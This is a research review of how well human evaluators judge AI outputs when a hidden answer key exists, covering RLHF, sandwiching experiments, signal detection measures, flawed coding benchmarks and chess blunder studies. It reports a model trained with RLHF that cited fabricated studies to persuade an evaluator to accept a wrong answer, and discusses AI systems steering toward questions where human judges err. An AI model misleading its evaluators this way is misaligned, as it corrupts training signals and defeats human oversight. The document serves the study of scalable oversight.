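# How accurately people evaluate AI outputs when the correct answer is known

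## What is measured when the correct answer is known

People often judge AI output by marking an answer right or wrong, approving or rejecting code, or picking the better of two replies. Some of these judgments are mistaken, and usually nobody finds out which. Researchers can find out when they have an independent record of the correct answers, such as the official solutions to an exam, the location of a bug they planted in a program, or a computer's complete solution of a chess position. In this report, the evaluator is the person who judges, and the answer key is the record of correct answers, which the evaluator does not see.

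Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give an example of one such mistake in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their evaluators had three minutes to read a question about a long passage, a language model's choice between two answers and its argument for that choice, and to decide whether the model was right. One question was about redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read. Answer A was that it could improve the publications overall, and answer B was that it would bring publishers more money. The model picked B and cited many studies on the gains to national economies, evidence that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator accepted the answer, commenting: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The correct answer was A, according to an answer key based on the votes of three to five people who had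 no time limit. The model was small and far weaker than current ones, so the case illustrates the mistake well but is poor evidence of how often people make it today.

### Why researchers test people on questions with known answers

Accepting a wrong answer matters because developers build on evaluators' judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators rate a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model until its outputs earn high predicted ratings. When evaluators accept a wrong answer like the one about open access, this process trains the model to produce more like it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgment at every stage, from selecting training data to auditing AI systems and supervising them at work. The decision to release a system can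 also depend on human judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether AI systems are safe. If that research contains undetected errors, developers could deploy a dangerous system in good faith. The paper argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise.

The worry is mostly about questions to which nobody knows the answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dependency trap" in which people want AI most where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need that same judgment to know whether they can trust the AI. Researchers can study this problem with exam questions because an answer key that evaluators cannot see does not change their position. A person who cannot tell whether a program will run is no better able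 to tell if a researcher has already run it, but the researcher can then count the person's mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes similar assumptions in the part of its *Cognitive Science* research agenda on systematic human error: the model has more expertise than the people rating it, and someone could in theory establish the quality of its outputs, even if the raters cannot see it at the time.

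Nobody can directly check whether error rates carry over from questions with a known answer to questions without one. A reader of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an AISI post, asked how an experiment could confirm a bound on human error if many of the important questions have no true answer to compare with. The reply, which only partly answered the question, was that in some cases a larger team with more expertise and more time can get a more accurate answer, which can serve as the standard for everyone else.

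The best-known experimental design in this field, sandwiching, relies on the same idea. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. In this design, the model is sandwiched between two groups of people because it is better at some task than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model, or to judge its work, without help from the experts, who come in only at the end to score how well the participants did. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all human experts, except that here the experts can still catch their mistakes. Sandwiching tests methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to let people correctly judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do.

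Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that was often wrong. Answer keys from two existing datasets replaced the experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. On specialised exam questions, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, compared with 66% for the model's best score by itself and 90% for experts, according to published estimates. Working alone, one of the five participants on the exam questions scored 84%, well above the model, and one of the five on the other task scored 89%. The researchers excluded both from the results because the experiment is about people who do worse than the model on their own. They also told participants the correct answer after every question,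 which people supervising a truly superior model could never have.

Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the claims sounded confident and plausible. Their headline figures cannot be used to tell how often this happened, because a score of 75% combines this failure with others. Some of the success may also have come from deference, as Recchia and colleagues later suggested, with participants accepting the model's answer because it was the model's. Measuring the failure separately requires sorting the judgments.

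### Four outcomes and two evaluators

An evaluator can accept a correct output (a correct acceptance), reject a wrong one (a correct rejection), accept a wrong one (a miss), or reject a correct one (a false alarm). The miss rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of *correct* outputs that the evaluator rejects. Names differ between papers. Wen and colleagues call the miss rate the "false positive rate" because they count judging an output correct as a positive judgment.

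Suppose two evaluators each judge the same 200 outputs, of which 150 are correct and 50 wrong. The base rate of errors is therefore 25%. Evaluator A accepts everything. Evaluator B takes more trouble, with these results:

| | 150 correct outputs | 50 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| B accepts | 120 correct acceptances | 15 misses |
| B rejects | 30 false alarms | 35 correct rejections |

Evaluator A accepts all 200 outputs, so A is right about the 150 correct ones and misses all 50 incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 75% and a miss rate of 100%. Evaluator B is right about 155 of the 200, for an accuracy of 77.5%, with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%. Their accuracy is nearly the same, although A's result requires no ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

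The reason is that accuracy depends on the base rate as well as on the evaluator. If *b* is the base rate of errors, then

accuracy = 1 − [*b* × miss rate + (1 − *b*) × false alarm rate].

An evaluator's accuracy depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. If 5% of outputs are wrong, evaluator A, who accepts everything, scores 95%, while evaluator B, who catches 70% of the errors but rejects 20% of the correct outputs, scores 79.5%. If half are wrong, A scores 50% and B scores 75%. A scores higher whenever the base rate is below about 22%. Accuracy figures from studies with different base rates are therefore not comparable, and an accuracy figure is close to useless without its base rate. The miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that an evaluator accepts, does not have this problem, but it does not show how many of the accepted outputs are wrong. When 50 of 200 outputs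 are wrong, B accepts 135, of which 15, or 11%, are wrong. At a base rate of 5%, that share would be about 2%, although B's miss rate would still be 30%.

Overall accuracy can hide the same kind of difference in real data. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on questions with reference answers, and counted the most common answer among three raters as the group's answer. Unaided groups were right on 62.5% of all questions, and groups who saw up to three candidate answers from a model were right on 61.7%. But on the questions the model got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on the questions it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The raters gave their own answers instead of judging an output, so a wrong answer is not strictly a miss, and the study compares conditions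 without establishing cause.

### Sensitivity and threshold

One evaluator may miss fewer errors than another because they are better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, or because they are more willing to reject any output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect signals in noise, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

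The theory supposes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the evaluator. Correct outputs arouse less on average and wrong ones more, but both vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The evaluator rejects an output when suspicion passes a certain level, the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their common standard deviation. An evaluator with d′ = 0 cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. To calculate it one needs the share of wrong outputs rejected, the share of correct outputs rejected, and the function z, which turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For B:

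d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37.

The average wrong output thus arouses 1.37 standard deviations more suspicion in B than the average correct one. B's threshold for rejecting an output is 0.84 standard deviations above the average correct output, slightly past the midpoint between the two averages, so B leans a little towards accepting. The calculation doesn't work for A, who never rejects anything. A may be unable to see errors or may see every one and accept it anyway, and the record would be the same in both cases.

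Suppose B becomes stricter without getting better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. To halve its miss rate to 15%, B has to lower its threshold for rejecting outputs so far that the false alarm rate rises to about 37%. B then rejects about 56 correct outputs instead of 30, and accuracy drops to 68%. If B instead aims for the highest possible accuracy, it should reject fewer outputs, because there are three correct outputs for every wrong one. The best threshold for this raises accuracy to 81% but also raises the miss rate to 55%. An evaluator who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore miss more than half of the errors in this example, and a larger share if errors are rarer. Whether this is bad depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and accuracy treats the two as equal.

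Researchers sometimes set the threshold for acceptance themselves. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that an output was correct, on a scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so an undecided answer of 50% counted as rejection. If 50% had counted as acceptance, the same answers would have produced at least as many misses and at most as many false alarms.

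When an evaluator sees a correct and a wrong output side by side and has to choose between them, the threshold has little effect, because the evaluator only has to decide which looks more suspicious. The only possible error is choosing the wrong output, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Under the standard model, someone with B's sensitivity would pick the correct output about 83% of the time. This is higher than B's 77.5% on single outputs, but it doesn't indicate greater skill, since the sensitivity is the same.

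### Random and systematic error

B's miss rate of 30% could arise in different ways. Every evaluator might have a 30% chance of accepting each of the 50 wrong outputs, or they might all accept the same 15 and reject the other 35. One evaluator's score is the same either way, but the results differ when several people judge the same outputs. If nine people judge independently and the majority decides, the miss rate falls to about 10% in the first case and stays at 30% in the second. Voting can also make a miss more likely. If 70% of people would accept a wrong output, a majority of nine will accept it about 90% of the time.

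Random error is the kind that more judgments average out. Systematic error leans the same way across evaluators or items, and more of the same judgments only confirm it. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws the practical consequence: against noise one can put the same question to people more often, whereas against systematic error one has to find different questions to ask. Among the sources of such error AISI lists limited attention, flawed reasoning, cognitive biases, moral blind spots and people's idiosyncratic prior beliefs. In a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, add some distortions that psychologists know well from other tasks, such as anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, and satisficing, in which people stop searching at the first option that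 seems good enough. How far these operate when people judge long AI-written texts is less clear; the proposal notes that researchers have rarely applied that literature to the case. A study in which only one person judges each output has no means of telling the two kinds of error apart. (Faults in the answer key can also pass for errors by the evaluators, and they too will all point one way.)

### What an evaluator's "situation" can mean

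People often say that human error depends on the situation, and "situation" can mean the item being judged, the evaluator's beliefs about the model, or the working conditions.

The item includes the subject, the length of the output and how hard any error in it is to spot. An error rate is an average over a collection of items, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* shows why the choice of collection matters. The post formally states the hopeful assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ. That distribution could be the questions people normally receive, or the questions that reach them once AI systems have trained to win arguments before a human judge. Suppose people err on 1% of ordinary questions. If the trained systems steer towards questions inside that 1%, people may be wrong nearly every time, even though their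 judgment is no worse than before.

Beliefs about the model are a separate matter, since two people can see the same output and expect different things from the model. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and had them research each question online for about 20 minutes. After this research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

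In signal detection terms, an evaluator who expects few errors has a reason to set a high threshold for calling an output wrong, and a higher threshold raises the miss rate. If the evaluator also looks less closely because of this expectation, sensitivity falls and the miss rate rises further.

Working conditions are the factors other than the item and the evaluator's beliefs, such as the time allowed, the pay, the number of outputs already judged that day, and the layout of the screen. The evaluator who accepted the answer about open-access journals had three minutes for a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people confirmed or rejected information that an AI system had extracted. One experiment varied what participants learned before they started, and the other varied how the information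 appeared during the task. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors. The first may have worked by changing what participants believed about the system, so the effects of conditions and beliefs are not always easy to separate.

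## Building a test with known answers

All the rates defined so far depend on the answer key, since a judgment counts as a miss only if the key lists the output as wrong. Some keys are close to mathematically certain, while others record what two or three experts thought after searching the internet for half an hour. An evaluator's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of key was used.

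### Solved chess positions

A chess tablebase is about as reliable as an answer key can be. It lists the result with best play for every position that has only a few pieces. Programmers build it by working backwards from finished positions, such as checkmates, where the rules settle the result. The program labels a position a win for the player to move if at least one legal move leads to a position already labelled a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every legal move leads to a position already labelled a win for the opponent. It repeats this step until it can label no more positions, and those that remain are draws.

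Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, use these results to define a blunder as a move that worsens the result the player could have forced. Someone who turns a won position into a drawn one has blundered, and someone whose position is already lost cannot blunder, so the researchers left lost positions out. From about 200 million amateur games played online and about a million games between top players, they extracted the positions with at most six pieces. This gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players, each with a label that nobody can reasonably dispute. (Two rules about draws complicate the labels slightly, with an effect the researchers call negligible.)

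Tablebases cover only the last phase of a chess game. A game starts with 32 pieces, and a tablebase for positions with seven pieces already took more than a hundred terabytes when Anderson and colleagues wrote. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, later announced the first free one, which Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made. Tablebases also treat two moves as equally good if both keep the draw, even when one gives the opponent a much harder problem. Anderson and colleagues discuss a softer definition that would count the less challenging move as a kind of blunder, but they do not use it.

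### Engine estimates

For the rest of chess, researchers rely on an engine such as Stockfish, which searches possible continuations to a certain depth and returns an estimate in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A deeper search can change the estimate. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, a preprint on openings that Stockfish rates as level, Park (2026) deepened the search in five stages and kept only positions where the last three estimates roughly agreed. This makes an accidental reading less likely, but a stable estimate can still be wrong.

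A chess engine ranking one move above another does not make the lower-ranked move an error. If the engine rates one move at +60 centipawns and another at +30, both may still lead to a draw with best play, in which case a player who chose the second made no mistake. Anderson and colleagues rejected engines as a source of error labels for this reason. Labels based on these rankings would mix the player's mistakes with the engine's own peculiarities. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) checked engines against a tablebase in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, but such checks are possible only in positions where the tablebase could supply the correct answers itself.

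To get error labels from an engine at all, one has to convert centipawns into something that matters to the player and then choose a cut-off. Lichess, a free chess site, explains why the raw number will not do: losing 300 centipawns in a level position is a major blunder, while losing 300 in a position already won makes almost no difference. The site therefore converts the estimate into a winning percentage, with a formula given in the blog post *Exploring the python-chess module*:

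Win% = 50 + 50 × [2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1]

A player who goes from 0 to −300 centipawns drops from 50% to about 25%, while one who goes from +1,000 to +700 drops only from 97.5% to 93%. However, according to Park, Lichess fitted the formula for these percentages to games by players rated around 2300, far above most amateurs.

The choice of cut-off then decides what counts as an error, even when the move and the engine's estimate stay the same. A post on the Lichess forum quotes cut-offs from the site's code of 0.3 for a blunder, 0.2 for a mistake and 0.1 for an inaccuracy, and interprets them as losses of 30, 20 and 10 percentage points. On that reading, the drop from 50% to 25% is only a mistake, although Lichess calls it a major blunder. The code and Lichess's description are consistent if the cut-offs apply to the term in square brackets, which runs from −1 to 1, because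 0.3 on that scale is a loss of 15 percentage points.

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows one way to reduce the problem. Epoch AI generated 100 positions and used the chess engine Stockfish to pick ones with a single best move, which excludes positions where the engine only slightly prefers one move to another. Epoch AI also removed positions whose solution was an obvious capture. The answer key still depends on the engine's accuracy, and because of poor record-keeping Epoch AI could not later establish which version of Stockfish it had used.

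Even a perfect estimate would only describe play at the engine's level. Park examined 1,661 popular openings that Stockfish rated within 10 centipawns of equal. Human results from them favoured one side more than the players' ratings predicted, typically by about two percentage points. The direction was much the same when Park repeated the measurement on a separate set of accounts. Players choose their openings, so the difference may partly reflect who plays them.

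### Hidden tests for code

For programs, the answer key is usually a set of tests that the author of the code cannot see. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each with a description of a fault and tests from the change that originally fixed it. Some of the tests fail until the fault is repaired, and the others check that everything else still works. A model proposes a change from the description, without seeing the tests, and the change counts as correct if it passes all of them. A study of human code reviewers could use these results as its answer key.

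Passing the tests shows that the program worked on the inputs the developers thought to try. But the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix can fail even if it is correct, or pass even if it is wrong.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) investigated the first kind of fault. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single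 fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems its model did badly on, and faulty tests are one cause of bad results. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, and those alone are 16% of the full 500, more than the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated were flawed.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for the opposite fault, tests that pass wrong code. They used language models to help write stricter tests and applied them to 11,041 changes that had passed the original ones. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%). In one problem, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 changes without the conversion had passed. Some of the 2,184 rejections may be wrong,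 because language models also helped decide which variant solutions counted as correct. An earlier project by some of the same researchers, *UTBoost* by Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), found 345 wrong changes recorded as passing in two versions of the benchmark. Part of the cause was that the program that read the test logs misread the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines.

Both faults distort the scores of human reviewers graded against such a key. If the tests are too strict, the key counts a reviewer's acceptance of a correct change as a missed bug. If they are too lax, it counts a real bug the reviewer spotted as a false alarm, which happens more often to better reviewers.

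OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Human engineers and a procedure built around AI agents both checked the tasks, but they disagreed about what was wrong with them. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common choice of main fault was tests that check too little, compared with 4.1% for the agent-based procedure.

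Reviewers may also judge something other than whether a change works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. A maintainer who rejects a working change has not necessarily made an error, so the tests are a fair answer key only if the researcher asks reviewers whether the change works, not whether they would accept it into the project.

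### Passages, planted errors and expert annotations

When no program can check the answer, researchers can give the people who make the answer key an advantage over the evaluators. Many oversight experiments use questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, mostly stories. The people who made the key had read the whole text, so they had the evidence for the right answer, although a question can still be ambiguous. The evaluators see only quotations from the text, or none of it. However, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that a method that works when information is artificially restricted may not help with problems that are hard because they require expertise.

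*FindTheFlaws* is an attempt to supply harder material. It contains five datasets of long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with notes on the errors. The researchers have so far used it to test how well AI models find errors, but it also suits experiments with people. The last column gives the number of items the researchers consider reliable in the published version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026).

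| Dataset | Source of the wrong material | Check | Reliable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medical exam questions) | GPT-4's own mistakes | two clinicians, plus the exam's key | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (hard science questions) | GPT-4 drafts, most of them revised by experts | 20 validators, 17 with a relevant PhD | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science, finance) | errors planted by GPT-4 | the researchers | 190 of 190 |
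| Python650 (programming problems) | bugs planted by GPT-4, and arguments about the code | test cases and two programmers | 1,266 of 1,296 |
| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | model arguments for opposite answers | two or three experts per sentence | 372 of 452 |

The procedures for marking flaws differ. For the science questions, experts tried to make each flawed solution subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, while keeping the first error clear enough that other experts would place it at the same step. For CELS, experts went through the arguments sentence by sentence. In surgery and Lojban, a sentence counts as flawed if both reviewers objected to it and as ambiguous if only one did. About a fifth of the surgical sentences were ambiguous.

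These notes let a researcher check whether an evaluator who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw. Without them, an evaluator who objects to a correct step gets full credit. The gap between reaching the right verdict and giving sound reasons for it can be large, at least for AI models. In Python650, GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each program. Human programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict.

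The medical questions show that an expert answer key can be unreliable. The clinicians could look things up and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet individual clinicians agreed with the exam's official key only 51 to 59% of the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians gave the official answer. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were hard, whether the key was wrong, or whether the doctors, who were mostly British, were following different standards from those of the American exam. They marked all 97 as unreliable. This makes the remaining key more trustworthy, but it probably also removes many of the hardest questions, where people's judgment of AI output is most in doubt.

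### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check a theorem's proof when both are written in a formal language. It verifies that every step follows from the ones before it. If it accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a fault. The program cannot verify whether the formal theorem means the same as the sentence in ordinary mathematical English that an evaluator has to judge. A rejected proof is weaker evidence than an accepted one, because the theorem may be true and the proof merely incomplete.

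For the Lojban questions, a formal check did not settle which sentences were grammatical. A parser, which applies the language's grammar mechanically, had verified the sentences marked as correct, but one of the two expert reviewers challenged 18 of the 48 questions on the grounds that neither answer was grammatical. The other reviewer replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the rule at issue makes a sentence ungrammatical.

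### What a faulty key does to the results

Suppose an evaluator gives the wrong verdict on 5% of outputs, and the key is wrong on 5% of them independently. With only two possible verdicts, the evaluator and the key disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

measured error rate = 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%.

The measured rate is almost double the true one. When both are wrong they agree, and the evaluator gets credit for an error.

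Independence between a judge's errors and the key's is a strong assumption. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give the example of a key that is right 90% of the time. A judge who is always right scores 90% against it, but so does a judge who is right 80% of the time, repeating all of the key's errors and making as many again elsewhere. In the example above, a measured rate of 9.5% is compatible with any true error rate from 4.5% to 14.5%. Resnick and colleagues warn against assuming that an automated classifier's errors are unrelated to those of the people who made the key. If anything, the warning applies more strongly to human evaluators, who may have learned the same misconceptions as the experts.

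Errors in the answer key distort miss rates more than overall error rates when wrong outputs are rare, so a key good enough for a balanced test can be useless for a realistic one. Suppose 100 of 2,000 outputs are wrong, and the key is wrong 5% of the time. The key lists 95 of the wrong outputs as wrong, but also 95 of the 1,900 correct ones. A perfect evaluator accepts those 95 correct outputs and so appears to miss half of the 190 outputs listed as wrong. If 1,000 of the 2,000 outputs were wrong, the same key would give the same evaluator a miss rate of 5%.

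The answer key also has to stay secret. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions, evidently from training data. Its GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Human evaluators can search the web for answers, so Recchia and colleagues kept only those medical questions whose answers did not appear on the first page of Google results.

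### Choosing the errors and their frequency

Natural errors are those a model makes by itself, so they are what evaluators will meet in practice. But experts have to find them before the experiment starts, and any they miss are marked correct in the answer key. When researchers plant errors instead, they know where the errors are and can compare a flawed solution with an otherwise identical correct one. However, the text may also contain errors nobody planted, and the planted errors may be unlike those a model would make. Some may also not change the final answer, as with four of the corrupted solutions in Modified TheoremQA.

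How test items are selected matters as much as where their errors come from. Python650 includes only planted bugs that GPT-4 failed to notice when asked to look for them, and about 80% of the answers in Adversarial MedQA are wrong because the researchers chose questions that the model tended to fail. Because both datasets are deliberately difficult, the share of errors people miss in either one would be a poor forecast for everyday use.

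A test with a realistic share of wrong items contains very few errors, which makes the miss rate hard to measure. At a base rate of 5%, 100 items include 5 wrong ones. If an evaluator misses 2 of them, the miss rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) of about 12% to 77%, too wide to distinguish a careful evaluator from a careless one. If half of the 100 items are wrong and the evaluator misses 20 of the 50, the rate is again 40%, but the interval narrows to about 28% to 54%. To include 50 wrong items at a base rate of 5%, the test would need 1,000 items. Most experimenters would rather raise the share of wrong items, but people may behave differently when errors are common, as a later section discusses.

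Experimenters also have to decide whether to tell evaluators what share of the answers are correct. Recchia and colleagues began doing so at question 150, telling the clinicians that the model got only about 20% of this set right. The clinician who answered every question then agreed with the model less often, but still 57.6% of the time, down from 69.1%. The other clinicians' combined rate was almost unchanged, at 53.7% before and 54.1% after. The first clinician's drop may not be due to the information, because the later questions were different.

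Showing evaluators a correct and a wrong output side by side discloses that exactly one of the two is wrong. Such a test cannot measure how readily they would reject an output shown by itself.

### People and items as samples

Twenty people who each judge the same 5 wrong outputs produce 100 judgments, but these are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. Some errors are easy for almost everyone and others fool almost everyone, so the result depends heavily on which 5 errors the researcher happened to pick. The uncertainty has three parts. If *P* people judge *W* wrong items each, then roughly

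variance of the measured miss rate = (variance between people) / *P* + (variance between items) / *W* + (remaining variance) / (*P* × *W*).

Suppose the miss rate averages 40%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between items and 10 between people. With 20 people and 5 wrong items, the standard error is about 14 points, whereas treating the judgments as independent would give 5. Recruiting 200 people instead of 20 lowers it only to 13.5. Using 50 wrong items with the original 20 people lowers the standard error to 5 points.

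Items can also come in clusters. Several sentences in CELS belong to arguments about the same question, so an evaluator who misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. Recchia and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters instead of single items.

Epoch AI's chess puzzles show both kinds of sampling error at a small scale. Five players each attempted 20 of the puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%. The 95% interval is about 53% to 89% for the best score and 22% to 61% for the worst, so even these two intervals overlap. A player rated 2035 matched one rated 2400, and both beat a player rated 2265. The players also happened to get harder puzzles than average, on which AI models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower than on the full set.

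## Error rates in chess positions with a known result

A tablebase labels every legal move in a position with six pieces or fewer, so it shows both whether a player blundered and how many of the legal moves were blunders. Anderson and colleagues used both facts to test whether the player's skill, the time left on the clock, or the position itself best predicts a blunder. The players were choosing moves in their own games, so a blunder is a bad choice rather than a miss, where an evaluator accepts someone else's wrong answer.

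### Blunder potential

A position's blunder potential is the fraction of its legal moves that are blunders, or the chance that someone picking a legal move at random would blunder. A position with 20 legal moves, 8 of them blunders, has a blunder potential of 0.4. The figure is always below 1 because at least one move keeps the best available result. The researchers excluded positions where it was 0 because nobody can blunder in them. Positions with exactly one blunder and positions with exactly one sound move were especially common in both the amateur and the elite games.

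Players generally blundered more often the more blunders were available. When only one move was sound, they blundered more often the more alternatives it had, even though the sound move in such positions is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece.

Anderson and colleagues found that a very simple model roughly reproduces the error rates. It assumes that a player is *c* times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, which gives

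error rate = *b* / (*c*(*n* − *b*) + *b*).

With *c* = 1 the player moves at random. The best fit was a *c* of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the elite players. For a position with 20 legal moves, the model gives these error rates:

| | 8 blunders (potential 0.4) | 16 blunders (potential 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, *c* = 15 | 4.3% | 21% |
| Elite players, *c* = 100 | 0.7% | 3.8% |

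An elite player in the more dangerous position errs about as often as an amateur in the safer one. In this model, the odds of a blunder are *b*/(*n* − *b*) divided by *c*. Raising *b* from 8 to 16 multiplies those odds by 6, and replacing the amateur with the elite player divides them by 6.7, so the two changes almost cancel. The value of *c* describes the player and *b*/*n* describes the position, much as sensitivity describes an evaluator regardless of the base rate of errors.

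The researchers attribute the gap between 15 and 100 to skill, but some of the difference in *c* is probably due to time limits. Most of the amateurs were playing extremely fast games, a large share with three minutes per player for the whole game, whereas the elite games came from international tournaments, where players normally have far longer.

### Skill and the position

Chess players have an Elo rating, a number that goes up when they win and down when they lose. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and only a handful of people are above 2800 at any one time. A player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% of the available game points.

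Higher-rated players blundered less, and the proportional improvement with rating was about the same at every level of blunder potential. But Anderson and colleagues found that the position affected the blunder rate more than even very large differences in rating did. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, the weakest players blundered less often at any given blunder potential than the strongest did at a potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. The researchers connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute people's performance to their personal qualities when their situation explains more of it.

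A modest difference in error rate per item can produce a large difference in results over many items. This is why an 1800 player nearly always beats a 1200 player, even though knowing which of them is playing helps little in predicting whether the next move will be a blunder. If one player blunders on 2% of moves and another on 4%, and we treat the moves as independent, the first has a 45% chance of making no blunders in 40 moves and the second has a 20% chance.

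How much skill seems to matter also depends on who is in the sample. Blunder potential covers nearly its whole range in these data, while the amateurs' ratings cover only part of theirs. Skill would have explained more if the sample had included people who had just learned the rules. The finding therefore applies to experienced players, and an experiment that mixed experts with complete novices could easily produce a different result.

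### Positions where stronger players do worse

Some six-piece positions occurred several thousand times in the amateur games, often enough to plot the blunder rate against rating for a single position. Among the most frequent positions, Anderson and colleagues found several where stronger players blundered about as often as weaker ones and several where they blundered more often, although one would usually expect the blunder rate to fall as ratings rise.

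The players in these cases don't seem to have chosen a worse move on purpose, as players sometimes do to set the opponent a harder problem. In all the examples the researchers show, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so they had nothing to gain by giving up the win. The researchers don't explain these errors. Stronger players may have learned a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, but the researchers did not test this. They also don't say how common such positions are, only that some are among the positions that occur most often.

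If the same thing happens when people evaluate AI outputs, better-qualified evaluators would do worse than less qualified ones on some items, and adding more of them would not help, because voting cannot remove this kind of systematic error.

Park provides some evidence that players of different strengths have trouble with the same positions. Some openings that Stockfish rates as equal tend to favour one side in human play. In these openings, the size and direction of the advantage among players rated below 1500 correlated at 0.40 with those among players rated above 1800. The pattern found in October 2025 appeared again in June 2026, even in games between accounts absent from the October analysis. However, Park measured the results of whole games, not individual errors. The effect was also usually small, and only 71 of the 1,661 positions shifted the expected score by five percentage points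 or more in both separate groups of accounts.

### Time left on the clock

To measure the effect of time, Anderson and colleagues used only the games with three minutes per player. The blunder rate rose sharply as the clock approached zero but changed little above roughly 10 seconds. A player with a minute left for the rest of the game did little better on the next move than one with 15 seconds.

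The position also mattered more than the time left. Among players rated 1500 to 1599, those with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than those who had over a minute left but faced a position with a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Even players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left, in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4, blundered less often than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left in positions with a potential of 0.8. Extra time reduced stronger players' error rates by a larger proportion than weaker players', and it helped everyone less when the blunder potential was high.

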